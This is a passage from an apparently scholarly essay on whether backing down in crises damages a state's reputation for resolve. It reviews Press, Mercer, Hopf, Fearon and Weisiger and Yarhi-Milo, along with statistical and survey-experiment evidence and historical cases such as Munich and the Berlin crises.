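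Press answers that the military balance drove German judgements, and most of the speech supports him. Hitler said that Britain could send at most three divisions to the Continent, had 150 anti-aircraft guns, and would not have a much stronger navy before 1941 or 1942. He said that France was short of men and its artillery was obsolete. The Allies could attack from the Maginot line, the French border fortifications, which he thought impossible, or impose a blockade, which he expected to fail because the East would send Germany grain, cattle, coal, lead and zinc. Stalin had just agreed to a pact, so Poland could expect no help from Russia. Hitler also spoke about interests, saying that Britain had an enormous stake in a war and little to gain. He said it would not risk eight million pounds on Poland, although it had put five hundred million into China.

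Hitler's hurry is even better evidence for Press. He said that these favourable circumstances would be gone in two or three years, and that the British did not want war before then. He expected a better-armed Britain to behave differently. If he had thought British leaders were cowards by nature, he could have waited, because he would have expected them to back down in 1942 too.

Still, the remark about Munich needs explaining. Earlier in the speech Hitler also argued from character and experience. He called the Allied leaders below average, said that there were no "men of action" among them, and reminded his commanders of earlier gambles that had succeeded despite others' warnings. A different version of the speech, which Fordham University reproduces, connects Munich to his prediction far more directly. In it Hitler says that he met the French and British prime ministers, "those poor worms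 Daladier and Chamberlain in Munich", and then predicts, "They will be too cowardly to attack." He immediately adds that they might try a blockade, and that Germany could withstand one. But in this version he bases the prediction itself on Munich, and Russian raw materials are the insurance in case it is wrong.

There are two accounts of the speech, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single sentence. Hitler was also encouraging nervous generals, which gave him reason to mock the enemy whatever he thought. It is reasonable to conclude that his argument rested mainly on present power and partly on contempt for the men he had met. That is enough to count against "if and only if", but it falls well short of supporting the popular version of the story, in which Munich alone convinced him.

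British motives complicate the lesson of Munich further. Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that British leaders believed by 1936 that the balance had already moved in Germany's favour. On this account, they made concessions to delay a war, which they did not expect to prevent in the end, until rearmament could reverse the balance. They hoped this would happen by the end of the decade. If so, an observer who attributed the retreat at Munich to a shortage of aircraft would have been roughly right, and should have expected Britain to be firmer once the aircraft arrived. Britain and France declared war two days after the invasion of Poland. Hitler had misjudged their willingness to fight, though he was correct that they could do little for the Poles.

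### Why rivals explain a retreat by circumstances

Mercer's argument that retreats may be harmless does not depend on Press's account of how leaders assess threats. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), he drew on attribution theory, the part of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. Someone who sees a driver run a red light may attribute it to his character, thinking him reckless, or to his circumstances, supposing that he is rushing to a hospital. Only the explanation by character gives a reason to expect him to run red lights in other circumstances.

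Mercer applied this to states, arguing that a retreat creates a reputation for irresolution only if the observer attributes it to the state's character and uses that to predict what the state will do in different circumstances. If the observer thinks the state gave way because its fleet was in dock, the retreat does not give it a reputation for irresolution.

People are biased in choosing between the two kinds of explanation. As NIDS summarises the psychology, they tend to attribute their own good behaviour to their character and their bad behaviour to circumstances. Mercer argued that observers explain other people's behaviour by character when it is unwelcome and by circumstances when it is welcome. A government that has just won a concession from an enemy is pleased, and attributes the concession to the pressure it applied or the enemy's weak position rather than concluding that the enemy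 is soft. A government that meets resistance is annoyed, and concludes that the enemy is stubborn or aggressive.

| What the observer sees | Is it welcome? | How the observer explains it | Reputation that forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival backs down | Yes | Circumstances | None |
| A rival stands firm | No | Character | For resolve |
| An ally backs down | No | Character | For irresolution |
| An ally stands firm | Yes | Circumstances | None |

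The theory therefore implies that enemies are the observers least likely to conclude from a retreat that a state lacks resolve, although politicians fear that retreating will embolden them. Allies are more likely to draw that conclusion, but a state cannot win them over by fighting, because they will attribute its firmness to the situation. Mercer therefore advises that a reputation for resolve is not worth a war. In the two-round model, s is the chance that whatever caused the first retreat will also govern the next dispute. Mercer's argument implies that a rival who has just been given what it wanted considers s close to zero. In that model, any value below 0.28 was too low for a retreat to invite a challenge.

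Mercer expects a state's record of firmness to impress its enemies, while Press expects it to matter as little as a record of retreat. *Revisiting Reputation* infers from Mercer's view that a state should face fewer challenges after fighting and winning, but that backing down should make no difference. The statistics in the previous section support the prediction about fighting and winning but contradict the one about backing down.

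In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer tested deterrence theory against the psychological account using three crises before the First World War: the First Moroccan Crisis of 1905–06, the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 and the Agadir crisis of 1911. The crises are useful to compare because the same powers kept meeting and took turns giving way. Germany tried to break up the new friendship between Britain and France over Morocco, found itself almost alone at the conference that followed, and settled for little. Russia then had to accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia after a German demand. If retreating made a great power look weak, Germany's enemies should have taken it less seriously after 1906, and Russia's enemies should have taken Russia less seriously after 1909.

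*America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013) quotes a 2013 essay in which Mercer wrote that he had found leaders worried about looking irresolute, but that their worries were often mistaken. Backing down did not lead adversaries to discount a state's later threats. However, three crises among half a dozen European governments are a narrow base for a general law, and a historian sorting remarks into "character" and "circumstances" has to make many close calls. A diplomat who writes that the Russians gave way because their army had not recovered from the war with Japan is plainly talking about circumstances, but a remark that the Russians are in no state to fight could refer to either.

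Mercer also studied a second set of observers, in the Korean War, and used the evidence to answer Truman directly. In June 1950 Acheson was certain that American credibility with the European allies was at stake. Mercer found that the French were indeed worried, but about American resolve, which they feared might start a major war over a place of no strategic importance. This fits his theory, because an ally's firmness counts as welcome only when the ally's friends want it. Later in the war Acheson feared that the Chinese thought the United States, in the CIA's words, "too feeble or hesitant to make a genuine stand". Mao Zedong actually believed that the Americans meant to destroy his revolution, possibly with nuclear weapons, according to the passage from Mercer in The American Conservative.

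*Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007) challenges Mercer's psychological theory by examining how militant Islamists saw American and Soviet interventions in Muslim countries from the 1980s onwards. These observers wanted the superpowers gone, so Mercer's theory predicts that they would explain each withdrawal by circumstances. The article argues that such observers can give the enemy a reputation for irresolution even for an act they welcome, because their biases make them want to see it as weak. The same biases keep them from giving the enemy credit for resolve when it stands firm. This argument reverses both of Mercer's predictions about rivals but leads to nearly the same advice, because a superpower that fights to impress such an audience will not succeed.

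The disagreement matters because it is about which observers are biased and in which direction. A foreign ministry that has negotiated with a rival for years may understand the pressures the rival was under, but a movement whose recruits need to believe that victory is near has little reason to consider them. Survey experiments have since tested Mercer's and Press's claims on ordinary people and some elites.

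### What Soviet leaders learned from American defeats

American governments fought or intervened in poor countries partly to convince Moscow, the audience they cared about most, that the United States would also defend Europe and Japan. In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Hopf examined the public speeches and writings of Soviet leaders and foreign-policy specialists, and recorded the lessons they drew from each American defeat and success.

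The defeats included Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Iran and Nicaragua. The successes ran from the fall of Ghana's pro-Soviet president in 1966 to the American invasion of Grenada in 1983. Vietnam mattered most because no other defeat was as long, as costly or as public. If the Soviets did not infer irresolution from Vietnam, they were unlikely to infer it from Nicaragua. Hopf titled the chapter "A Crucial Case for Deterrence Theory ... Which It Does Not Pass".

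The main result, according to *Revisiting Reputation*, is that Soviet leaders inferred nothing from American conduct in peripheral regions about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. After Vietnam, they were surprised that the United States had sacrificed so much for something so remote from its own interests. Lyndon Johnson had feared nearly the opposite reaction. Schelling had argued that fighting for a place of doubtful value teaches the adversary something, and the Soviets did learn that the Americans would fight for such a place. But they did not conclude from the American defeat that they could now take Berlin.

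Under Ronald Reagan, the United States set out to roll back Soviet gains in the Third World. Hopf found that neither Leonid Brezhnev nor Mikhail Gorbachev drew the lessons Washington intended from American successes. Brezhnev was committed to pursuing both détente with the West and revolution in the Third World, and he interpreted new events to fit that policy. American officials believed that confronting the Soviets in distant places would reassure allies in Europe and Japan, but Brezhnev thought the allies reacted in the opposite way. The evidence from the Middle East between 1967 and 1980 fit deterrence theory better, though Hopf thought it also showed that the theory needed to be expanded.

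One objection to his use of public statements is that Soviet leaders did not publish their private calculations. But the bias in those statements may strengthen his evidence here, because communist politicians had every reason to tell their audiences that the capitalists were losing their nerve, and they still did not extend that claim to Europe. On the other hand, a government seeking détente might have avoided saying that the other side was weak, even if it thought so.

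The finding is also narrower than commentators sometimes suggest. It concerns whether Soviet leaders applied lessons from the edges of the Cold War to its centre. The Soviet Union sent arms and advisers to Angola the year Saigon fell, and invaded Afghanistan four years later. Hopf's main result does not rule out that Vietnam led Soviet leaders to expect little American resistance in Angola, even if they had no doubt that the United States would defend West Germany.

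### Anarchy and regional stakes

Shiping Tang goes further than any of them. According to *Revisiting Reputation*, he argues that reputations for resolve cannot form at all because the international system is anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises or rescue them from their mistakes. A government that wrongly takes its rival for a coward may find itself in a war it cannot win, so it is safer to assume that a rival will fight, whatever it did in the past.

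The two-round model gave the same result for a dispute over something vital, where a failed challenge would do the challenger so much harm that it held back even after the defender had retreated. Tang in effect treats every dispute as one of this kind.

Tang's argument does not hold as a general law. If governments always assumed the worst about their rivals, they would hardly ever challenge anyone, yet there have been many disputes since 1816. Argentina's junta, for example, did not assume the worst about Britain. The argument is most convincing where a mistake would be catastrophic, as between nuclear powers in Europe, and the sceptics have drawn much of their evidence from such cases. Other sceptics struggle to explain why so many leaders would believe in reputation if it were an illusion. *Revisiting Reputation* partly exempts Tang, who describes the belief as a kind of cult, from this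 criticism.

Vesna Danilovic used statistics to study extended deterrence, in which a major power tries to protect another country from attack. She compared how well the protector's interests in the region and its reputation predicted success, and found that regional interests were the better predictor. This suggests that a potential attacker can judge a protector better by how much it trades with the region, or how many allies it has there, than by how it behaved in its last crisis.

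This supports Press's ranking of the two factors but not his stronger claim, because one factor can predict better than another even when both matter. Interests and reputation are also hard to separate, since an observer may have learned a state's interests by watching what it fought for. The next section discusses this reply.

### Standing firm after a retreat

So far the sceptics have argued that observers overlook a retreat or explain it away. Jervis made the odder point that a retreat gives a state more reason to stand firm next time.

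Most governments believe that backing down harms their reputation. After backing down once, such a government fears that another retreat will permanently mark it as irresolute, so it will fight over an issue it might otherwise have conceded. A rival that understands this should expect resistance. But if rivals expect resistance after a retreat, the retreat has not damaged the state's credibility, and the government's fear was groundless. Conversely, a state that has recently won may feel secure enough to make a concession.

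The size of the effect needed is not large. In the two-round model 35 defenders retreated, 5 of them firm and 30 soft, and the challenger assumed that every soft one would yield again. Let a fraction x of the soft defenders resist the second demand because they want to repair their image. The chance of meeting resistance is then

(5 + 30x) / 35,

and this reaches 40 per cent when x is 0.3. If three in ten of the soft defenders stiffen, a retreat no longer makes them worth challenging, although nobody has changed his mind about their character.

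For example, Russia gave way over Bosnia in 1909, and when Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia five years later, Russian ministers thought they could not do so again. Russia had also rebuilt much of its army by then, so Press's theory can also explain why it stood firm.

Joe Clare and Danilovic found a related pattern in a larger set of cases. Among enduring rivals, which are pairs of states that clash repeatedly, a country that had backed down in a past crisis was more likely to start a later dispute. *Revisiting Reputation* interprets this as evidence that such states are trying to rebuild their reputations, much as Ford did over the *Mayaguez*. But the same pattern would also appear if these states simply wanted back what they had lost, or had armed since the crisis. Jervis also described refusing to yield when another state starts a dispute, which is not quite the same as starting one.

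The paradox only partly fits Press's argument. It assumes that leaders care about their own reputations, which he documents, but it also assumes that rivals expect a firmer response because they remember the retreat, and he says they don't remember it. If he is right, rivals won't notice that the state has become firmer, and they may challenge it when it is least willing to give way.

### Present weakness

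Weakness is still dangerous on this view. Hitler's speech lists reasons to attack opponents while they were still badly armed. Press agrees that credibility is valuable and disputes only where it comes from. On his theory, a government that wants rivals to believe its threats should acquire the means to carry them out and threaten only over things that matter to it.

A retreat can also do harm unrelated to reputation. Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications along with the Sudetenland, and the rest of the country fell to Germany within six months without a battle. Even a rival who ignored the past would have noticed that Germany now held the fortifications.

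The same reasoning applies to AI labs. If a rival judges the chance of punishment from the victim's present power and interests, a long record of punishing thieves won't protect a badly guarded lab's weights, but better security will, even if every earlier theft went unpunished.

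## Why the archives and the statistics disagree

Press read what officials told one another during crises and found that they almost never mentioned the other side's past retreats. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted disputes over nearly two centuries and found that a state that had just backed down was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge. Both findings could be correct. Retreats may influence governments in ways that records of crises rarely capture, or the statistical result may reflect something that accompanies retreats but has nothing to do with reputation.

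### Interests learned from the record

If a minister tells the cabinet that a neighbour cares little about a disputed island, Press would class the remark as a judgement about interests. But the minister may think so because the neighbour gave up a similar island five years ago. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that retreats should matter mainly indirectly, by shaping judgements about interests. Once a challenger has used the record to estimate how much the defender cares, it need not mention the old incident again.

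Press allowed for this, writing that a leader's use of an adversary's history "to assess the adversary's interests or military power" would be evidence for reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo complain that he then looked mostly for leaders who cited past actions outright. Harvey and Mitton similarly complain that his division between past actions and present interests is artificial, because governments learn about a rival's interests partly from its past actions.

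Some of Press's evidence survives this objection. Counting the reasons officials gave cannot rule out the indirect route, but he also tracked whether Soviet credibility rose or fell. If Khrushchev's lapsed deadlines had taught the Americans that Moscow cared little about Berlin, Soviet credibility should have fallen whether or not anyone mentioned the deadlines, but it rose. The growth of Soviet nuclear forces could have hidden a small loss of credibility, but is less likely to have hidden a large one. Press's German evidence is weaker. Hitler told his commanders in 1939 that Britain would not risk much for Poland, but we cannot tell from a transcript whether he would have thought so if Britain had fought for Czechoslovakia.

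Dafoe and colleagues offer another reason why the archives seldom mention reputation. People in a meeting rarely repeat what everyone there already knows, so a familiar reputation will appear in the minutes less often than its importance warrants. This is partly convincing, but officials also knew the military balance well and discussed it constantly. Perhaps they did so because troop movements change daily during a crisis, while a state's record of past behavior does not.

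The indirect route also needs positive evidence. Without it, any remark about interests could be attributed to the memory of a past retreat, and no document could count against reputation. Saddam Hussein's case provides some. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016) trace his belief that Americans would not tolerate heavy casualties to observations going back two decades. He said that the United States had left Lebanon in 1983 as soon as some marines were killed, and he drew the same lesson from its withdrawal from Somalia and its caution over Kosovo. Anyone who recorded only his conclusion, that the Americans would not accept a bloody fight for Baghdad, would have taken it for a judgement about the present.

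### Before a crisis and during one

Timing may also explain part of the disagreement. A state's record is available before a crisis starts, so a challenger that takes it seriously will already have used it to decide whether to challenge. Once the crisis is under way, diplomacy and troop movements give the challenger fresher evidence. In the two-round model, a retreat lowered the estimated chance that the defender was firm from 50 to 14 per cent, and the arrival of an army on the border then raised it to 77 per cent. The retreat would therefore prompt a challenge that the army's arrival would end. A historian who read only the papers from the second stage would find officials discussing the army rather than the retreat.

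Records should therefore affect general deterrence more than immediate deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon went further and argued that a good reputation can look useless, or even harmful, to anyone who studies only crises. He set out the reasoning most fully in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002):

1. Before making a threat, a challenger estimates how likely the defender is to fight.
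2. Threatening and then backing off is embarrassing, especially for a leader who faces criticism at home. A challenger that is unwilling to fight will therefore make a threat only if it expects little resistance.
3. When the defender looks firm, these opportunists stay away. Most of the challengers that remain are willing to fight.
4. The defender knows this and has little reason to bluff, so its warnings are sincere. They usually fail anyway, because the challenger expected resistance from the start.
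5. When the defender looks soft, many opportunists make threats. An unexpected warning sends them home, even if they are not sure that the defender means it.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose a defender has 100 potential challengers, 20 determined and 80 opportunists. A warning stops all of the opportunists and none of the determined challengers.

| | Defender looks firm | Defender looks soft |
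|---|---|---|
| Determined challengers that make a threat | 20 | 20 |
| Opportunists that make a threat | 4 | 60 |
| Total crises | 24 | 80 |
| Crises in which a warning works | 4 (17%) | 60 (75%) |

A defender that looks firm faces 56 fewer crises than one that looks soft. But the firm-looking defender's warnings fail in five out of six of the crises it does face, while the soft-looking defender's warnings usually succeed. A researcher who had records only of the crises that happened would wrongly conclude that looking firm is a disadvantage.

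Fearon finds the pattern in July 1914. Austrian leaders expected Serbia to reject their ultimatum, so Serbia's mobilisation did not surprise or stop them. German leaders thought British intervention much less likely. When a clear British warning reached Berlin on the night of 29 July, the chancellor cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint, though by then it was too late. In an earlier dispute, over Venezuela's debts, Germany had not expected the United States to resist at all, so a concentration of American warships in the Caribbean was enough to bring about arbitration, even though it was weak evidence that President Theodore Roosevelt would go to war.

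Selection may also explain a disagreement over how often deterrence works. Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes among the 58 crises in Huth's study. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined much the same history, accepted only 10 cases as genuine, and found at most two successes. They excluded cases where they doubted that the challenger meant to attack or that the defender meant to resist. As Fearon points out, this removes opportunists from the sample, the challengers most likely to respond to a warning.

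Fearon's own test on the 58 crises mostly fits his argument. A defender allied with the threatened country was somewhat more likely to fight for it, but its warnings were less likely to work. The same was true of a defender close to the threatened country. Trade did not fit the argument, because a defender that traded heavily with the country was more likely to fight and its warnings were also more likely to succeed. The sample is small and the measures are crude, as he admits.

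The argument weakens Press's evidence from 1939 more than his evidence from the Berlin crises. Hitler was choosing a victim, so the Allies' record could have influenced him before the crisis over Poland began. The Americans and British in Berlin were responding to a series of Soviet threats, not choosing a target. They had to judge each new threat after seeing the last one lapse, which is when they ought to have discussed the Soviet record. Their silence about it is still hard to explain if reputation matters.

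### Why bullying also brought trouble

Huth found that both retreating and bullying led to trouble with the same opponent later, which could mean that reputation and resentment both mattered. He had sorted past encounters by whether the defender bullied its opponent, gave way, or reached a stalemate. But Fearon noticed that Huth had compared each group with all the other cases, including pairs of states that had never had a crisis before. Deterrence failed in only 2 of the 18 cases without an earlier crisis, but in 18 of the 40 with one. This comparison therefore made all three kinds of encounter look harmful, though the result for stalemate was weak.

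It is more informative to compare the three groups with one another. Fearon calculated that differences as large as those in the data would appear about one time in three even if the defender's past conduct had no effect. He concluded that an earlier crisis is mainly a sign that both states care about the issue. This removes much of the support that Huth's cases gave to reputation and most of the support for the bullying effect. Either effect could still exist, because a moderate one could easily go undetected in 40 cases divided into three groups.

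The larger data do show a slight sign of resentment. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note in *Revisiting Reputation* that the protective effect of a victory became slightly stronger when they left out the opponent that had lost. The loser has the best evidence of the winner's resolve, but it also has a motive for revenge that bystanders lack.

Grieco's mixed results suggest a similar problem, because a state that yields without fighting has both failed to use force, which was associated with more repeat challenges, and suffered a defeat, which was associated with fewer. Which factor has more influence probably depends on how much the opponent still wants, as Jervis would expect.

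### What the numbers may be measuring

Weakness may also explain both why a state yields and why rivals challenge it afterward. If so, they might have challenged it even if nobody had noticed that it yielded.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for power, but their index is each state's share of the world total on a few demographic, economic and military measures. Hitler's list of British deficiencies in 1939 included anti-aircraft guns and the number of divisions Britain could send to the Continent. An index of national totals would leave out most of this. That is a serious problem for a test of Press's theory, because he expects rivals to act on such details. If a state yields because its air defences are poor and a rival then threatens it for the same reason, the threat will look like an effect of reputation in the statistics.

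The fixed-effects test, which compares each pair of states with itself over time, accounts for permanent weakness, such as being small and next to a large neighbour, but not for temporary weakness. A country that loses an ally or goes through a civil war may both yield and attract challenges for several years, then recover. The test also drops every pair that never had a dispute, because there is no change to explain. This excludes most pairs of states, including any in which a reputation for resolve prevented every dispute.

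Another worry, similar to Fearon's complaint about Huth, is that states with no recent retreats include many that were never in a dispute. But when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked only at states with at least one dispute in the previous ten years, the effect shrank but remained substantial. They got similar results when they measured a state's retreats and victories relative to all its recent disputes.

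Bias can also make the effect look too small. Dafoe and colleagues point out that leaders who care about reputation will try to avoid retreating when a retreat would be most damaging. The retreats in the data are therefore disproportionately the less damaging ones, and their average harm understates the harm a worse retreat would do.

Temporary weakness seems the hardest of these objections to answer. It could account for part or most of the doubling, and the published tests don't show which. But it doesn't easily explain why backing down over territory was so much more strongly associated with new territorial challenges than backing down over other issues was. A general weakness should invite demands of every kind, though a badly defended province would invite territorial ones in particular.

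### The exchange of October 2016

The argument over measurement became public in *War on the Rocks*, a national security website. The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain had written there that Americans exaggerated the importance of credibility. She had studied crises from 1945 to 2007 in which the United States used threats to try to change another state's behaviour. By her account, it always carried out these threats, yet after the Cold War most of them failed.

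Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo replied on 4 October that she was looking in the wrong place, since reputation has most of its effect before a crisis begins. Eight days later, in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), she answered that she had been testing only what she called the "take-action reputation" theory. This theory holds that failing to carry out one threat makes the next one ineffective, so the United States must carry out all of them. She accepted that a country's record probably influences others in some broader sense, and that nobody would take American demands seriously if the United States never followed through on anything.

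Her evidence strongly suggests that following through is not enough to make threats succeed. We can learn much less from it about the harm from failing to follow through. If the United States carried out every threat in her sample, she had no broken threats to compare them with.

The two sides disagreed less about Saddam than they seemed to. Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that he expected the United States to attack in 2003 but resisted anyway, because he doubted that it would accept the costs of overthrowing him. She distinguishes three kinds of resolve: willingness to start military action, to bear its costs, and to inflict violence on the opponent. Saddam thought the United States had plenty of the first but not enough of the other two. However, he had formed that opinion by watching Americans leave Lebanon and Somalia. This evidence suggests that past conduct did matter to him, though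 what mattered was how the United States behaved under attack, not whether it carried out its threats.

She also objected that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had not measured reputation, since a reputation is a belief and their data record only how disputes ended. She thought they had shown only that states that are good at winning disputes fight less often afterwards. She was right that the data don't include beliefs, but her explanation fits the finding about victories better than the one about retreats, because their main measure of a bad reputation leaves out states that fought and lost. When they added cases in which the yielding state had used force, the effect was sometimes weaker. That is what we would expect if reputation matters, since a state that fights before giving in has shown some resolve.

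### How much a doubled risk amounts to

*Revisiting Reputation* gives relative risks but not the yearly chance of a challenge for a typical pair of states, so this example uses an invented figure for that chance. Suppose a state has ten potential challengers, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a dispute with it in a given year. It can expect one challenge every 20 years. If a retreat doubles the risk, the rate rises to one every ten years at first, then falls as the effect fades.

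Suppose the extra risk shrinks by a tenth of its starting size each year, as the study's measure of reputation does. Over the decade, the retreat then adds

10 × 0.005 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.1) = 0.275

challenges, or about one for every four retreats. With the 60 per cent increase that the study found among bystanders, the figure is about one for every six. Many of these challenges would be threats or border violations and would never become wars.

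A government deciding whether to fight would have to weigh that against the losses that fighting is certain to bring. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo do this themselves, and they disagree with Schelling about what a reputation is worth. They thought losses like those in Korea would be far too great to accept for the sake of reputation in 2016, when they saw no adversary comparable to the Soviet Union. They still thought reputation valuable to the United States, which has commitments in several regions and cannot concentrate its forces in all of them at once. In the illustration, a state with 40 potential challengers would face about one extra challenge for every retreat.

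### Evidence that would settle it

Few scholars now defend either extreme. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler credit the newer books with bringing scholars closer to agreement and identifying when observers are most likely to rely on a reputation. Yarhi-Milo is a party to the dispute, so the review is not neutral, but Jervis had spent decades pointing out how often governments exaggerate the danger of retreat. Harvey and Mitton, who argue firmly that reputation matters, concede that fighting solely to protect one is foolish.

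The most useful evidence on the remaining disagreement would be records of how governments chose their targets before any crisis began. More transcripts of crisis meetings or another reworking of the dispute data would probably not settle it. An intelligence appraisal comparing several possible targets would be ideal, especially if the government then left some of them alone. Historians could check whether the government's estimate of a country's interests fell after that country backed down, even though the country's forces and actual stake had not changed. This would detect the indirect route even if nobody mentioned the retreat. If the estimate changed only when the country's defences did, Press would be right and the statistical pattern would probably come from weakness.

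Records of how governments decide whether and whom to challenge are scarce. A government that considers a challenge and decides against it may write little down, and it has no reason to publish what it does record. The best-known account of a choice of target, the Argentine foreign minister's reasoning about the Falklands, dates from after Argentina's defeat.

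## What observers infer in survey experiments

Governments seldom leave records of how they judged another country's resolve, so some political scientists ask people to judge an invented country. They describe a crisis, tell some readers that the country backed down in the past and others that it stood firm, and ask how likely it is to fight this time. The researchers assign these histories at random, so the country can't have backed down because it was weak. That possibility is the main doubt about the statistics on real disputes.

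Many of these studies are conjoint experiments, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a case to measure how much each one matters. For example, they might flip one coin to decide whether a country is strong or weak and another to decide whether it backed down or stood firm in the past, and repeat this for thousands of descriptions. The strong and weak countries will then include about the same share of past retreats, so subtracting the average rating of the weak countries from that of the strong ones gives the effect of strength. Researchers can measure the effect of a past retreat by grouping the same ratings by whether the country backed down.

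Survey respondents never have to say what influenced them. This helps with a problem in archival records, where officials may not have mentioned a reputation that was already familiar.

### Power, stakes and past retreats

Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2021) used this method with about 2,000 Americans in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* Each respondent judged eight disputes between two unnamed countries, whose power, stakes, past conduct and moves in the crisis varied from one dispute to the next. Strong military power raised the perceived chance that a country would stand firm by 16.4 percentage points, high stakes by 14.8, and mobilising troops by 12. A past retreat by the current leader lowered it by 11.1 points, and a past retreat by another leader lowered it by 9.1.

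Power and interests mattered most, as Press would expect. But respondents also took account of the country's record, which Press holds that leaders ignore when they judge an adversary's threats. Even knowing the military balance and the stakes, they found threats less credible from a country that had backed down. Another argument is that retreats matter because they reveal how little a state cares. These respondents already knew the stakes, so much of the 11 points probably reflects something else. Outside a survey, where observers have to guess at the stakes, a retreat could matter more.

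Press can answer that his theory is about leaders on the brink of war, who have every reason to think harder than survey respondents. A comparison of Americans with Israeli legislators does not settle whether politicians would judge a country less resolute because of a past retreat, since it covered only costly signals. These are moves such as a public threat, which is embarrassing to abandon, or a mobilisation, which costs money whether or not war follows. The legislators disagreed about how much such moves reveal, partly according to their attitudes to military force, whereas the Americans' judgements hardly varied with their views on foreign policy.

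Mercer's theory is harder to test with unnamed countries, because it depends on whether the observer welcomes the retreat. Someone reading about Country A has no reason to be pleased or annoyed by what it did. The American results contradict the simple claim that retreats leave no impression, but they provide little evidence about what a rival infers after winning a concession.

Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, used a real country, China, in their scenario. They surveyed 13,051 people in 11 countries around China, including Japan, India, Vietnam and Australia. Respondents imagined an accidental clash in a disputed area that killed people on both sides, after which China demanded to arrest their country's commander. People who thought China militarily strong put the chance that it would use force at 65.5 per cent, almost six points higher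 than everyone else. The more people disliked China, the more resolved they thought it, and dislike was a similarly powerful predictor.

That fits Mercer's idea that people readily see firmness in a state they dislike. It seems to count against the argument about militant Islamists, that hostile observers prefer to see their enemy as weak. But Chubb and colleagues did not randomly assign people's feelings toward China, so people may dislike China because they expect it to open fire, rather than the other way around.

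China's record made less difference to respondents' estimates than one might expect. China fought India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979 and 1988, and has more recently seized disputed territory from India and the Philippines. Respondents put the chance of force at 58 per cent in India, 68 per cent in Vietnam and 63 per cent in the Philippines, against a regional average of 64 per cent. Respondents also thought force and economic punishment equally likely, although in recent years China has punished many countries economically and fought no major war. These comparisons are rough, since each country's scenario concerned its own dispute with China.

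### Leaders and their predecessors

In Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo's experiment, a past retreat by a different leader damaged a country's perceived resolve about four-fifths as much as one by the current leader. A new leader therefore inherits most of the country's reputation, which is broadly consistent with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's dispute data.

In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth conclude that how much of a country's reputation a leader inherits depends on who makes the decisions. They told 1,804 Americans about a territorial dispute and varied whether Country A had stood firm or backed down in its last two disputes with the same opponent, whether the same leader had been in charge, how much control that leader had over foreign policy, and which side was stronger. Respondents put the chance that Country A would stand firm this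 time at 35 per cent if it had backed down before and 80 per cent if it had stood firm.

When the leader had complete control, the difference between a firm record and a weak one was 51 points if the leader had made that record and 28 points if a predecessor had, so the leader's own conduct accounted for about 23 points. When the leader had very little control, it still accounted for 16 points, so respondents held even a near-figurehead partly responsible for what the country had done.

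A second study replaced Country A with Iran. In its scenario, nuclear talks had collapsed after a bombing, Iranian-backed terrorists had killed American tourists and scientists, and the United States had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Even with this detail, a record of standing firm raised the perceived chance that Iran would stand firm from 32 to 66 per cent. The leader's personal share of this effect was 11 percentage points when the leader had high control and 5 when the leader had low control.

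Mercer expects rivals to learn from a country's firmness but not from its retreats. Like the responses about unnamed countries, Americans' responses about Iran cannot test this, even though Iran is a rival. Renshon and colleagues compared countries that had stood firm with countries that had backed down, and did not include a country with no record. If Mercer is right, the 34-point gap would still appear, but it would come entirely from the countries that had stood firm.

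The effects here are also three or four times as large as the 11-point effect in the broader conjoint experiment. Readers of the abstract scenario learned of two past disputes with the same opponent and had little other information. Renshon and colleagues advise paying more attention to an effect's existence and direction than to its size.

### Conduct at home

In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. His national security adviser called this Reagan's first foreign policy decision. An aide to House Speaker Tip O'Neill reported that Soviet officials O'Neill met in Moscow were impressed. All the witnesses are American, so the story is better evidence of what American officials hoped than of what Soviet officials thought. In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) tested whether domestic choices affect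 a leader's reputation abroad.

They began with the two-round model that scholars commonly use for repeated crises, but made the first round a domestic choice. A leader can stand firm, which has downsides but may achieve more, or take a safer course. A foreign challenger watches and then decides whether to make a threat. What the challenger learns from the leader's choice depends on two conditions.

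Cost similarity is the chance that standing firm at home costs this leader the same as fighting abroad would. Shooting protesters and going to war both kill people, so a leader who can tolerate deaths in the first case may tolerate them in the second. Refusing to compromise on a health bill may bring failure and public anger, as a war may, but it doesn't involve killing people.

How much leaders bluff depends partly on salience, which is how much the domestic matter means to the leader compared with an international crisis. A leader in a minor crisis may fight mainly to impress the next challenger, so that challenger can't be sure the leader would fight again. A leader whose survival in office is at stake focuses on the current issue, so the choice is more likely to be sincere.

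A numerical example shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose the cost of fighting is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among leaders, and each has an even chance of winning something worth 0.5. Fighting is then worthwhile only for leaders whose cost is below 0.25. But if the first round is another international crisis, everyone with a cost below 0.75 stands firm. Leaders with costs between 0.25 and 0.75 lose by standing firm, but they know the challenger will then leave them alone in the second round. Only a third of the leaders who stood firm would fight if someone threatened them again.

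When costs at home and abroad are certain to match, the share of firm leaders who would fight is

p / (p + 1/θ),

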